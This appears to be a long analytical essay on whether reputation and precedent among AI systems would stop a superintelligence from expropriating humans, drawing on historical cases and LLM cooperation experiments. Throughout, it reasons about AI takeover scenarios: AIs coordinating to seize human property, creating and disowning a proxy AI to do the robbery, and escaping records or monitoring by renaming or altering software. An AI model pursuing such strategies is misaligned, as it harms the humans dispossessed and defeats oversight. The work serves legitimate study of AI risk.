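Yudkowsky and Soares offer a comparison that closely fits that period. They imagine a city in which mice make the big decisions by running over a board marked with the options. By law, the mice own most of the property and the humans must use it for the mice's benefit. Nobody could say exactly when this arrangement would end or what would replace it, but Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power. They likewise expect AIs to prefer nearly anything to a "joint hallucination" in which humans control almost everything on Earth.

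The prediction about the mice is surely right, partly because H is enormous compared with W. But the humans could evict the mice and go on respecting each other's houses, because no one in the city is halfway between the two species or expects to be treated like a mouse later. The A AIs are halfway, and they expect to be demoted themselves. The mice also received their property when the city was founded, in a system they never understood, while the AIs in Assadi's scenario would have bought and inherited theirs under the same rules as humans.

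The comparison is still useful against Assadi because the city could change without a revolution. The humans might tax any building whose owner doesn't repair it. Because the tax would apply to everybody, no human would fear being the next victim, but the mice would lose everything within a few years. AIs could do the same to humans with a tax on idle land or computers. Fear of precedent discourages AIs from singling humans out, but gives them much less reason to oppose a general rule that happens to ruin humans. The A AIs might object if they expected to own idle computers one day, though they could also ask for an exemption.

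### Three rival rules

Assadi admits that his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they would gain by switching from the present system to another focal point. He considers three alternatives: property for one AI only, property for AIs with superhuman skill at coordination, and property for all AIs but no humans.

A lone superintelligence would have no coordination problem and no reason to respect anyone's property. Assadi's only answer is that he thinks such an AI is unlikely. He argues that AIs are much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so they will have to work alongside humans for a long time before they replace them. His examples of AI weakness, such as trouble booking flights, describe the models of late 2025 and may not last, but his argument only requires that AIs overcome their weaknesses one at a time. He told Filan that the risk of a catastrophe such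 as human extinction might be 5% to 10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. The possibility of a single runaway AI was a large part of the reason for these estimates.

Property for AIs only is a simpler rule, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like it. Assadi asks why the line should fall between humans and AIs, when most natural ways of dividing the world never lead to war and many alliances might include both. He worries that denying AIs any rights would make the line obvious, as slavery did in human societies, but it is fairly obvious anyway. Short people can't be confident that a massacre of tall people would be the last, because the next one could just as easily be based on hair colour. The difference between a human and an AI is much larger than any difference between two people, and perhaps larger than any difference between two AIs, so AIs could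 more easily believe that a massacre of humans would stop there. Hanson's advice to integrate the groups is meant to blur the line. Uploads would blur it further, since an upload is a person who can do much of what an AI can.

Assadi spends longest on super-coordinators, AIs that could cooperate perfectly. They would not need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, so they could rob humans without losing anything. He doubts that AIs will cooperate this well, because two obstacles would remain even between perfectly rational agents. Each side knows things about its own strength that it can't reveal without giving up an advantage, and neither can easily bind its future self. He expects AIs to overcome these obstacles better than people do, but not to eliminate them, even by sharing source code. He thinks that coordinating better than humans wouldn't be enough to make robbing them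 attractive. He compares this to Amazon, which doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach even though it has legal structures and software he may never understand.

The usual objection is that humans don't respect the property of ants. Assadi answered with a point from the AI researcher Katja Grace, that people don't trade with ants because they can't talk to them. If they could, they might hire ants to clean the insides of pipes. Filan thought this made humans look more like ants, because an advanced AI might see humans as creatures that understand the joint-stock corporation but not what came after it. Assadi replied that anyone who starts out in a shared property system keeps the rights they can understand, and that basic ownership would be enough for humans to stay alive and get rich.

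Filan pointed out that animals seem to understand not wanting to be killed, and people kill them anyway. Assadi said that animals don't spare each other either, so they have no claim under a rule they don't follow. But the argument from precedent doesn't depend on what the victim deserves. Filan noted that by its logic, people should spare pigs for fear that AIs will one day treat people like pigs, and they don't. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about this, while AIs will know that better AIs are coming. Filan's impression was that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than others, but that most of them still eat meat. Because these people know about the danger, that is some evidence against the argument. It is weak evidence, since one person's diet has almost no effect on what AIs will do, whereas a superintelligence that robbed humans would be changing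 the rules for everyone.

Language was a great jump in coordination, and Filan also thought it would be an odd coincidence if humans had already made the last one. He wasn't confident about what the next would be, but his best candidate was the ability to accurately simulate somebody before dealing with them. Assadi replied that there might be no further jump, that it might matter as little as Amazon's advantage over the ice-cream seller, or that humans might be upgraded to make it too. If only some AIs made the jump, Assadi added, the others would fear for their own property.

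This last answer is the strongest, and Filan noticed that it gets stronger if many jumps are still to come. An AI with a new ability would hesitate to rob everyone who lacked it if it expected another AI to acquire a better one next year. After the last jump, the most capable AIs would have no stronger AI to fear, and humans would depend on the weaker AIs being willing to strike.

### When all the AIs take part

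Robbery could also spread from one AI to the rest. Filan imagined a case in which no AI has a good enough reason to expropriate humans, but each has a 0.5% chance of trying it anyway, and the others have less reason to hold back once one has begun. If the AIs decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is 39% among 100 AIs and 92% among 500. Assadi accepted that a chain reaction was possible, but thought AIs might prevent it by policing each other, as the US government should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land. Each AI would benefit from the policing but would prefer that another AI do it. A law solves this problem only if the AIs punish those who refuse to help as well as those who steal.

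A robbery that all the AIs planned together would be harder to prevent. If they agreed to take everything humans own and divide it among themselves, the argument from reputation would fail, because no AI outside the agreement would be left to judge the others. An AI that refused to deal with those that had robbed humans would have to refuse to deal with every other AI, and it would be guilty itself. No AI would strike or send help, because all of them would be part of the agreement.

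The argument from precedent is a little stronger, because the AIs at the meeting have to worry about their own future. The A AIs would want to know what will stop the B and C AIs from holding another meeting without them. If nobody can reassure them, they may refuse to take part, or demand a larger share than the others want to give. But if the strong AIs can make a promise that they can't later break, f falls to almost zero and the robbery is worthwhile whenever H is larger than K. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to manage this, for example by jointly building another AI that represents them both and that each of them trusts.

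Such a promise would bind only the AIs that made it. AIs built later, the D AIs, would know that the strong had once agreed to dispossess the weak, and they might be strong enough to do the same to the older AIs. The older AIs could protect themselves by making sure that every new AI honoured the agreement, and by refusing to build any that might not. Whether the precedent frightens them would depend on how sure they were that they could control new AIs in this way, and on whether any of them could secretly build a D AI of its own.

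## Evidence from human history and experiments

Strong states have often robbed weak ones while other strong states looked on, so history gives us some evidence of how onlookers respond. In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island in the Aegean, to make it a tribute-paying subject. The Melians were colonists of Sparta, Athens's main rival, but they had stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered their land. In *The Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides presents the talks before the siege as a dialogue. He probably composed much of it himself, so it is better evidence of how he understood the choice than of what the speakers said.

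The Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice because they held that questions of right arise only between equals in power, which is close to the rule of a selective keeper. The Melians therefore argued from Athens's own interest. They said every neutral state would look at Melos and expect an Athenian attack one day, so Athens would make enemies of states that had never thought of fighting it. Athens might also fall one day, and would then want others to listen to its own appeals to fairness. The envoys said they were content to take that risk.

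The Athenian envoys weren't much worried about the neutrals either. Those on the mainland were free, so they would be slow to take precautions. The envoys cared more about the peoples Athens already ruled, who believed that anyone still independent must be strong and that Athens left such people alone out of fear. These subjects would see friendship with Melos as weakness and crushing it as power.

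The Melians also expected Sparta to rescue them, because it would lose the confidence of its friends if it abandoned its own colonists. The Athenians replied that an ally looks for superior strength in those who ask for help, and that the Spartans would not cross a sea that Athens controlled. Sparta didn't come, and Melos surrendered the next winter. The Athenians killed the men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 colonists of their own. Some of the onlookers had helped Athens, with Chios and Lesbos supplying ships, and Athens's allies and the other islanders sending about 1,500 soldiers.

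In 413 BC Athens lost an entire army and fleet in Sicily. Thucydides reports that neutral states then felt they should march against Athens without waiting to be invited, since it would probably have attacked them next if it had won. Athens's subjects were ready to revolt even where they lacked the strength. Something like the Melians' prediction came true, though the neutrals were thinking of Sicily and moved only after Athens had lost. They also expected a short war that would do them credit.

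Xenophon writes in *Hellenica* that when Athens lost its last great fleet in 405 BC, nobody in the city slept that night, because the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and others. The rest of the Greek world, except Samos, deserted them at once. The Spartan commander Lysander gathered the surviving Melians and gave them back their island, and Plutarch writes in *Life of Lysander* that all the Greeks were pleased to see it. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy Athens, but Sparta refused to enslave a city that had done Greece great service in the Persian wars, some 75 years earlier. Sparta also had a practical reason to spare Athens, since it required the city to pull down its long walls, surrender all but twelve ships and follow Sparta's lead in war.

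Athens's reputation harmed it only when it was weak. A superintelligence that might one day lose a war with its peers would have reason to fear retribution, as the Athenians did on their sleepless night, but one with a secure lead would have much less.

The envoys' concern about their subjects adds a term that the argument from reputation usually leaves out. Let r be what a superintelligence gains by looking dangerous. It then keeps its bargain with humans only if

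q × d × V > c + r,

where q × d × V is again what it expects to lose with its peers by breaking the bargain, and c is what the humans' share costs it. Governments do seem to act on something like r. In a 2006 study of self-determination movements between 1956 and 2002, the political scientist Barbara Walter found that governments were less willing to make concessions to one movement when their country contained more ethnic groups that might later demand the same. Equals are harder to frighten than subjects, so r would be largest for a superintelligence that ruled many weaker AIs.

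### Treaties with Native American nations

Both sides of the argument about AI cite the treaties that the United States and the European powers made with Native American nations. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the colonisers drove tribes off land promised to them by treaty once the tribes could no longer resist. Any harm the colonisers expected to their reputations wasn't enough to stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that other states would never have fully trusted these countries anyway, so the countries had no spotless reputation to lose. They add that Europeans mostly kept their side of some treaties, and that some of the tribes involved still exist.

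Guive Assadi argues that the betrayal of the Cherokees made other tribes doubt American offers and worsened the wars that followed. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native peoples to take up modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. The government would then recognise their remaining borders. The Cherokees of Georgia did adopt modern farming and a system of government similar to the American one. Andrew Jackson abandoned the policy, partly out of racism and partly because the government couldn't keep white settlers off Cherokee land. Assadi told Filan that tribes further west would then refuse to do business with the United States and fight to the death, though he added that he was no expert on the period.

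The record supports only part of this. The Seminoles of Florida fought against removal from 1835 to 1842, in a war that killed about 1,500 American soldiers. But they were resisting their own removal, and the war began before the army marched the Cherokees west in 1838. The western tribes had good reason to distrust the United States, yet many still signed treaties with it, including large ones at Fort Laramie in 1851 and 1868. The United States seized the Black Hills in 1877, although the 1868 treaty had reserved them for the Sioux. A tribe that expected the government to cheat could still prefer a doubtful treaty to none. Jefferson's policy was also closer to Jackson's than Assadi suggests. In 1802 his administration promised Georgia that it would end Native land titles in the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms.

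Even if Assadi is right about the western tribes, they are the wrong audience for testing the argument from reputation, because they were in the same position as the Cherokees and could expect the same treatment. The argument concerns peers of the United States, such as Britain, which went on making treaties with it, settling part of the Canadian border in 1842 and the Oregon boundary in 1846.

In the same decade, several American states stopped paying their debts. Foreign creditors could not sue them in federal court, but most of the states agreed to repay anyway. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, cite the economist William English, who attributed the repayment to the states' concern for their reputations. This complicates Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that the colonising countries had little reputation to lose. American governments had a reputation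 among lenders worth protecting, and breaking faith with the Cherokees did not seem to endanger it. The comparison is loose, because the debtor states were mostly not the ones that wanted Cherokee land, but it suggests that lenders judged how governments treated their creditors separately from how they treated the Cherokees.

Native nations did better when more than one strong power needed them. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes how French and British officials around the Great Lakes had to compromise with Native peoples, because neither they nor the Native peoples could get their way by force and each empire wanted allies against the other. This ended after the War of 1812, when the United States no longer faced a serious rival in the region. Rivalry protected Native nations because the rivals wanted something from them. Thompson's model of competing superintelligences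 describes the same kind of protection, which would not help humans who had nothing to offer.

The same is true of the conquests that Assadi lists to show that strong societies rarely take everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility, and the Mongols taxed the Chinese after a nobleman talked them out of killing everybody and turning the country into pasture. Assadi says the Spaniards held back because it made the place easier to run. The Mongols wanted revenue. He doesn't claim that the conquerors in either case were trying to impress another power.

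India offers a better test, because several strong rulers could watch how the British East India Company treated its allies. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that the Company backed Mir Jafar, a commander in Bengal, to become its ruler, and that the Company soon ruled Bengal in practice. Four decades later, the ruler of Hyderabad, one of the largest states in India, still accepted an alliance that stationed Company troops in his territory. The Marathas, a rival power, had recently defeated him, and he needed protection more than a trustworthy ally. His dynasty lost control of its foreign affairs but, as Assadi notes, kept its lands and titles until 1948.

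### Tasmania and American slavery

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which total expropriation benefited those who carried it out. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population lost many technologies. He says British settlers found no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with when they arrived around 1800. The settlers killed many of the Tasmanians, and the government moved most of the survivors to a smaller island, where the majority died. He thinks the case differs from that of humans and AIs because the gap in technology was enormous from the start and the two peoples had never shared a system of property.

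The historian Henry Reynolds disputes the claim that there was no one to negotiate with. In the early 1830s the colonial government sent George Augustus Robinson around Tasmania to persuade the remaining groups to leave. In 1846 survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had made an agreement with the governor and kept their part of it. If Reynolds is right, Tasmania resembles the bargain with the young AI more closely than Assadi allows, since the weaker party gave up its position in exchange for promises.

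In 1830 the British colonial secretary warned the governor of Tasmania that a policy of extinction would leave "an indelible stain" on the government's character. Britain's conduct there did not become a diplomatic problem, and it would be hard to name a foreign government that trusted British treaties less because of it.

In the United States, one group had secure property for two centuries while another had none. Virginia made slavery hereditary through the mother in 1662, and by 1860 about four million people were enslaved. Courts protected planters' claims to both their land and the people enslaved on it. Foreigners who condemned slavery still trusted slaveholders to deliver goods. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, but its mills continued to buy most of their cotton from the American South.

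In a private note from about 1854, Abraham Lincoln made the argument from precedent against slaveholders. If A may enslave B because B is darker, he wrote, then A must be a slave to the first man he meets with fairer skin. If the reason is intellect, A must be a slave to the first man he meets who is cleverer. The argument is sound against anyone who really justifies slavery by degrees of colour or intellect. Slaveholders instead divided people into two groups, and the law of descent kept free white men in the group that could not be enslaved, however pale or clever their neighbours were.

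A line between humans and AIs could work the same way. Lincoln's argument about intellect is closer to Assadi's, in which each grade of AI fears the next. It would trouble AIs only if their stated reason for robbing humans was that humans were less capable, not that they were human. Still, the line in the United States did not hold forever. By the 1850s many white Northerners believed that slaveholders threatened their liberties too, and this fear helped the new Republican party win the presidency in 1860.

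### One reputation or several

Much writing on international law assumes that a state has a single reputation, so that breaking any agreement damages all the others. Downs and Jones argue that a state has several. They give the example of a teenager who is hired as an expert programmer but can't build a website. If he has just moved into the neighbourhood, his employer may decide that he is untrustworthy and drop a plan to have him look after the house. If she has known him for years as a faithful worker, she concludes only that he overrates his programming.

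They hold that when a state breaks an agreement, its partners should revise their opinion of its reliability only for agreements that are exposed to similar changes in cost and that the state values no more than the one it broke. A state keeps an agreement as long as the benefit exceeds the cost, and the cost changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cost each year is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 and is the same for two agreements, one worth 2 to the state and the other worth 9. The state breaks the smaller agreement in 80% of years and the larger in 10%. If it breaks the smaller one, a partner in the larger learns only that this year's cost is above 2, which raises the chance that its own agreement will fail from 10% to 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. If the state breaks the larger one, a partner in the smaller can be sure that its own will fail too.

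This reasoning doesn't depend on human psychology, so it should hold for AIs. Once humans have nothing to sell, an agreement with them is probably among a superintelligence's least valuable, and its peers would learn little from seeing it broken. The weakest AIs would learn more, because their own agreements might be worth hardly more to the superintelligence than the one with humans was. Downs and Jones draw a similar conclusion about states. In areas such as trade, reputation protects powerful states more than small ones, because other states value dealings with the powerful more.

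Downs and Jones make an exception for new states and for governments that break sharply with the past. These have no record, so others test them on modest agreements before trusting them with important ones. A new superintelligence would be in that position, and its promise to humans might be one of the few agreements its peers could check. But the exception is narrow, because it depends on the state expecting future agreements to be more valuable than its present ones, and they expect the effect to fade as the state makes more agreements.

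Downs and Jones also distinguish distrust from coercion, which corresponds to the difference between judges and enforcers. A state that distrusts another cuts back cooperation where it expects the next breach to hurt itself most, while a state that wants to change another's behaviour cuts back where that will hurt the other most. Sanctions against South Africa under apartheid were coercive, since nobody imposed them for fear that South Africa would be an unreliable trading partner. They note that the United States sometimes threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization over human rights but did not threaten to oppose its environmental or arms agreements, and that most states did nothing. They find almost no examples in the literature of a breach in one area ruining a state's reputation in every other, but their case is mostly theoretical, and a lack of recorded examples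 is not a statistical test.

Studies of alliances do find that reputation matters, but they test it among states that might ally with each other. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, found that whether a state had honoured earlier alliances when it had the chance affected both the alliances it later formed and its disputes. According to *Previous commitments & future promises*, the effect applies to leaders, who are less likely to form new alliances during their tenure if they have violated earlier ones. The same paper compares 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950, coding each condition as present or absent, and finds that other states forgive violators who had little choice.

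In *How International Reputation Matters*, LeVeck and Narang (2017) also give weight to excuses, arguing that a violation in hard times is weaker evidence of unreliability than one in easy times. This favours the argument from reputation, because a superintelligence that controlled a galaxy could hardly plead hardship for taking back a planet. Peers who reasoned as LeVeck and Narang expect states to would hold the breach against it, but they would still have to decide whether it showed anything about how the superintelligence would treat its agreements with them.

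Distrust also tends to be mild. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* argues that governments weigh a potential ally's record alongside their other immediate concerns. States often ally with unreliable partners anyway, and *International reputation and alliance portfolios* presents evidence that they hedge against the risk. They are more likely to place unreliable allies in alliances with many members than in two-party ones, and they form more alliances in case one fails. If peer AIs hedged in the same way, a superintelligence that robbed humans would get less value from its dealings with those AIs, but they would seldom shut it out.

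These studies compare breaches between states that had something to offer each other. None of them tests whether a state that cheats a party too weak to be an ally loses allies as a result, which is the question the argument depends on. The legal scholar Rachel Brewster also points out that a state can have a reputation for keeping its legal obligations without having one as a "good global citizen", and vice versa. It can keep every treaty it signs and refuse to sign the ones that would help others. Similarly, an AI that had never promised humans anything could rob them and still have a perfect record of keeping its agreements.

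A superintelligence that seized what humans own might still look dangerous to other AI systems. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that a state that violates international law may suffer chiefly because others come to see it as a security threat, rather than because they shut it out of future treaties. This fits the neutral Greeks better than a theory about promises does, since they feared that Athens would conquer them. Other AI systems would have to think that the superintelligence might try to seize what they own too, and that would depend mostly on whether it was strong enough to try.

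Human observers may also make mistakes that AIs would not. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), examined crises before the First World War and argued that statesmen attributed conduct they disliked to the other side's character and conduct they liked to its circumstances. If so, an ally seems unreliable by nature when it lets you down, but may not seem unreliable at all when it lets down somebody you don't care about. Mercer was writing about reputations for resolve, and this habit is no guide to agents that reason more carefully. But it is one reason the silence of European governments about the Cherokees might be weaker evidence about AIs than it looks. Those governments may have ignored real evidence about American reliability because they did not care about the victims.

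### What people infer from how someone treats a third party

In private life, people judge strangers by how they treat others. In 2016 the psychologist Jillian Jordan and colleagues published experiments in which a participant could pay to punish someone who had been selfish toward a third person. Another participant then decided how much money to entrust to the possible punisher, who could return some of it or keep it all. Participants entrusted more to those who had punished, and the punishers did return more. The inference was therefore accurate, which would matter to a peer AI deciding whether to judge a superintelligence the same way.

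When the possible punishers could also help somebody directly, they punished less often. Punishment then became a weaker sign of trustworthiness, and the other participants treated it as one, while helping remained a strong sign. People relied on punishment mainly when they had no better evidence. By the same reasoning, if peer AIs had better evidence of each other's intentions, they would pay less attention to how each had treated humans.

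Jordan and colleagues explain the link between punishing and trustworthiness without assuming that punishers are kind. Some people gain more than others from being trustworthy, for example because they expect to deal with the same partners again. The same circumstances can make punishing selfishness more worthwhile for them, since it deters others from cheating. Punishing can therefore signal trustworthiness, because untrustworthy people have less reason to do it. The same mechanism could exist among AIs if treating humans well were similarly connected to dealing honestly with peers. Expecting to meet a peer again gives an AI a reason to be honest with that peer, but not with humans, unless the peer already cares about humans or takes their treatment as evidence about the AI.

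Also in 2016, the psychologist Jim Everett and colleagues reported five studies of how people judge those who face a moral dilemma, such as whether to kill one person to save several. People preferred partners who refused to kill, thought them more moral and trustworthy, and trusted them more in games with money. In 2021 Everett and a larger group reported a related experiment on trust in leaders during the COVID-19 pandemic, with nearly 24,000 participants in 22 countries. Participants had less trust in leaders who endorsed harming some people to save more, and more trust in leaders who endorsed helping everyone equally. These findings don't show that people who refuse to sacrifice one person for several are actually more trustworthy.

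Everett and colleagues suggest that human moral intuitions may have evolved partly because people chose partners who expressed them. These intuitions may therefore resemble the general distaste for cheating that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. When people have the same habits toward everyone, cruelty to one party is fair evidence of how they would treat another. It is much weaker evidence for AIs if training gives them separate habits for different kinds of partner.

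AIs trained on human writing might inherit some of these judgments. Assadi thinks most frontier models already have values much closer to his own than the average human's are. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such habits to tend to fail in a superintelligence. If they are right, the experiments would be most relevant where one superintelligence had lost the human dislike of cruelty and its peers had kept it. Those peers might distrust it because of their dislike of cruelty. They would also have a sound reason to distrust it, because if its training had failed to make it honest with humans, that training might have failed in other ways too.

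## Whether a track record means anything for software that can be copied and altered

Athens was clearly still the same city ten years after it destroyed Melos. A superintelligence that robbed humans could have rewritten itself since, or could be one of a thousand copies, so a peer AI might have to ask whether it is dealing with the same agent. If the robbery is no evidence about the agent that peers now face, they have no reason to hold it against that agent.

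Developers already have this problem with language models, which are programs trained on text. A model with instructions, tools and a memory becomes an agent that can book travel or manage money. Some agents now hire and pay each other, and several projects propose to rate agents as eBay rates its sellers. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that such ratings can't work for today's agents.

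### What a reputation presupposes

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. Others judge what an agent does and attach a record to its name, and the record affects who will deal with it next. They think the loop needs eight things:

1. The agent persists, so that old ratings apply to the one people meet now.
2. Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
3. The same parties deal with each other repeatedly.
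4. The agent and the community both remember what happened.
5. Others can observe its behaviour or get reliable reports of it.
6. It suffers from a bad reputation.
7. A new identity is expensive.
8. Others learn from seeing somebody punished.

A track record means something for people because each person has one lasting body, feels punishment and is hard to duplicate. AI agents mostly lack these traits. An operator can swap the model, instructions, tools or memory behind a name without telling anyone, and a new prompt can change an agent's character. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, stay fixed while it works, so a punishment leaves no trace once somebody clears the memory. Anyone can shut down an agent with a bad record and start an identical one in seconds. Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative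 identity disorder, because the score attaches to a name that several personalities share.

A superintelligence would presumably keep its own memory, and it may not need to be able to suffer to have a reputation. When critics object that corporations have reputations but no bodies, Hu and colleagues reply that shareholders can lose money and executives can go to prison. Requiring someone who can suffer seems too strict. Kreps and Wilson's chain store protects its reputation only because giving in to a competitor would cost it future income. Similarly, an AI that wants paperclips would make fewer of them if its peers stopped selling it zinc, even though it would feel no pain. It remains doubtful whether a track record still belongs to an agent after the agent has changed.

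### A change of name

The simplest way for an agent to escape its record is to change its name. In 2001 Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that when new names are free, cooperation lasts only if everybody treats newcomers badly until they have earned trust. An operator can also keep the name and change the software behind it. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a permanent token and a public list of ratings, but it doesn't tie the token to a particular model or to a person who could be held responsible.

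Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can cheat and start again. Customers entrust it with business worth v in each period, and v grows with its rating and the length of its record. An honest agent earns a fee of e on each unit. A cheat takes a larger portion, p, and then pays R to rebuild its position. Leaving aside the cost of good service, cheating brings in more this period if

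(p − e)v > R.

Suppose e is 0.05, p is 0.5 and R, the cost of starting again, is 20. An agent handling business worth 10 gains 4.5 by cheating, which doesn't cover R, but an agent handling 100 gains 45. A good name therefore makes cheating more tempting, though the agent also loses the future business that the name would have attracted. That loss is small if it can quickly earn a new name. Gatta and colleagues consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In this example, a deposit of 25% of the business would cancel the immediate gain that remains after subtracting R when v = 100.

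For a superintelligence, R would probably be enormous, because its peers would recognise whoever held the humans' planet, and it couldn't return as a stranger without giving up what it had stolen. It would do better to build a separate AI, have it rob the humans, and then disown it. Its peers would then have to work out who ended up with the proceeds.

### Retraining and self-modification

An agent can also keep its name and change its character. Let m be the probability that an AI has changed in some relevant way since its peers last saw it act, and suppose that a changed AI is as trustworthy as one picked at random. If trust in a random AI is 0.90 and a breach would lower trust in an unchanged one to 0.50, trust after the breach is

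0.50(1 − m) + 0.90m.

When m is one half, trust is 0.70, so the possibility of change halves the loss of trust. It also halves the gain from a good record. A kept promise that would have raised trust to 1.00 now raises it only to 0.95.

An AI that rewrites itself will probably keep its aims, since an AI that wants zinc has no reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. An AI that breaks its promises will therefore probably still break them after rewriting itself. Developers who retrain an AI, however, can give it new aims, sometimes by accident. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model only to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws, and the model then behaved badly in unrelated conversations. A track record should therefore be a better guide to an AI that has modified itself than to one that somebody else has retrained. The exception is an AI that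 makes itself honest because its peers will reward it, though those peers would need proof of the change.

### Growth into something stronger

Growth in an AI's abilities is harder to judge because it can lead the AI to break a promise even though no one lied. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker AI might sincerely want to bind its future self, but the superintelligence could still regard the promise as someone else's.

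If AIs keep improving themselves, every long agreement between them will eventually be a promise that some weaker version made. An AI that disowned its bargain with humans because a weaker version had made it could leave its peers worried about which of their own agreements with it will lapse at its next upgrade. They would have a reason to reject that excuse even if they cared nothing for humans.

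Other AI systems could also excuse a superintelligence only for breaking promises it made in its childhood. A man of forty who ignores a promise he made at four may still keep one he made at thirty, and his business partners don't worry about this. The change from a young AI that humans could switch off to a superintelligence may be much larger than any later change. If peers see it that way, they can infer little from the broken bargain about whether the superintelligence will keep promises it made after that change.

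### Copies that share a record

Copying can make a reputation matter more. If a thousand agents run on the same weights, one agent's conduct is evidence about all of them. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents in which most products rely on three families of models, so a serious breach by one product could reasonably make customers wary of many others.

In one of the first section's examples, a superintelligence gained by robbing the humans of a share worth 1, because it expected to lose only 0.45 in dealings with its peers. If it is one of ten copies with the same aims and equally valuable dealings, and peers hold the robbery against all ten, the expected loss is 4.5, which exceeds the gain. Copies also give peers more chances to catch cheating. If each of 100 copies independently has a 1% chance of being seen cheating by peers, the chance that at least one is seen is 63%.

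One copy's record is evidence about the others only as far as their shared weights determine conduct. Hu and colleagues report that assigning a model a different persona can make its output up to six times as toxic without changing its weights. If one copy robbed someone, a peer would therefore want to know whether it acted on aims that all the copies share or on instructions that only it received. Somebody could also mislead peers by cloning a trusted agent, altering the clone and profiting from the resemblance.

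Copies of a superintelligence that robbed its creators might not be alarmed by the robbery. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that language models can become more cooperative when they see a score for how similar another player is to them, even though they see nothing of its history. A copy with the same weights could predict how the superintelligence would treat it by considering how it would treat the superintelligence, so it would have little use for evidence of how the superintelligence treated humans.

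### Watching agents instead of trusting them

Hu and colleagues want to replace ratings with constraints, and write that agents "should not be trusted—they should be watched". They propose a cryptographic link between an agent's identity and its exact model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. While the agent worked, software would compare its actions with its declared specification, and would restrict the agent or shut it down if it strayed. They leave open how large a change must be to trigger a new evaluation and how to stop agents from learning to evade the monitoring.

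If altering its software reset a superintelligence's record, a robber could erase its past with a trivial change. Its peers could prevent this by distrusting any AI that had just changed, but they would then treat honest AIs that upgrade themselves as badly as thieves. Shutting down a superintelligence also requires someone strong enough to do it. Humans would not be strong enough, and peers that were would probably watch for threats to themselves rather than to humans.

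Another proposal, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, is a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. It would keep its property when the AIs running it changed, so whoever ran it would have a reason to protect its standing. A superintelligence with large holdings would be in a similar position even without any law. Its peers could keep a record of whoever controls those holdings, however often that AI rewrote itself.

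### Experiments with language-model agents

Reputation changes how today's models behave when experimenters keep identities fixed. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), Ren, Fu and colleagues had 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some agents started out concerned for the group and others for themselves. After each meeting they rated each other, gossiped if they wished, and chose whom to stay in touch with. In the final rounds they cooperated 93% of the time, compared with 9% for agents without these abilities. Ratings mattered more than gossip, since cooperation stayed at 90% without gossip but fell to 46% without ratings. In another of their games, about 90% of the gossip was positive. If superintelligences also passed on mostly good news, word that one of them had robbed its creators might travel slowly.

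Hu and colleagues fairly object that this system works because its agents keep stable identities and configurations and nobody tries to manipulate them, which isn't true of agents on the open internet. Superintelligences may be more like the agents in the experiment than those on the internet, since there would be few of them and each would be hard to mistake for another.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a donation game. One agent can give up a small payoff to give another a larger one, and the same two never meet again, so a donor can hope for a return only from agents who hear of its generosity. Theory predicts that donations can continue if the game has no known end and the weight agents give the next round, relative to the present one, is at least the ratio of the smaller payoff to the larger. Without gossip, four reasoning models, which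 work through a problem before answering, never donated. When recipients could post public comments about donors, these models donated in 69% to 100% of rounds.

The comments also protected the group from cheats. Agents gave less and less to one that never donated. When two cheats praised each other and slandered everyone else, the honest agents still did better with most models, because they checked the gossip against their own experience. Vanderschraaf's slanderers did well against players who couldn't make that check. But when the agents knew which round was last, the reasoning models mostly refused to donate, even when they could gossip.

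Records helped much less in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a harder test in which six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, played four games where cooperation benefits the group and betrayal benefits the individual. On a scale where 0 means that everyone betrays and 100 that everyone cooperates, the models scored 7 without help. They scored 32 when each could see what its new partner had done in the last three rounds, and 80 when they could sign binding contracts. Ren's agents could drop bad partners, while these models met partners at random, which may partly explain why records helped less here.

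The models in *CoopEval* betrayed 80% to 100% of partners who had betrayed someone in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. If peer AIs behaved like this, a superintelligence would have a reason not to be caught robbing humans but would gain nothing from a history of treating them well.

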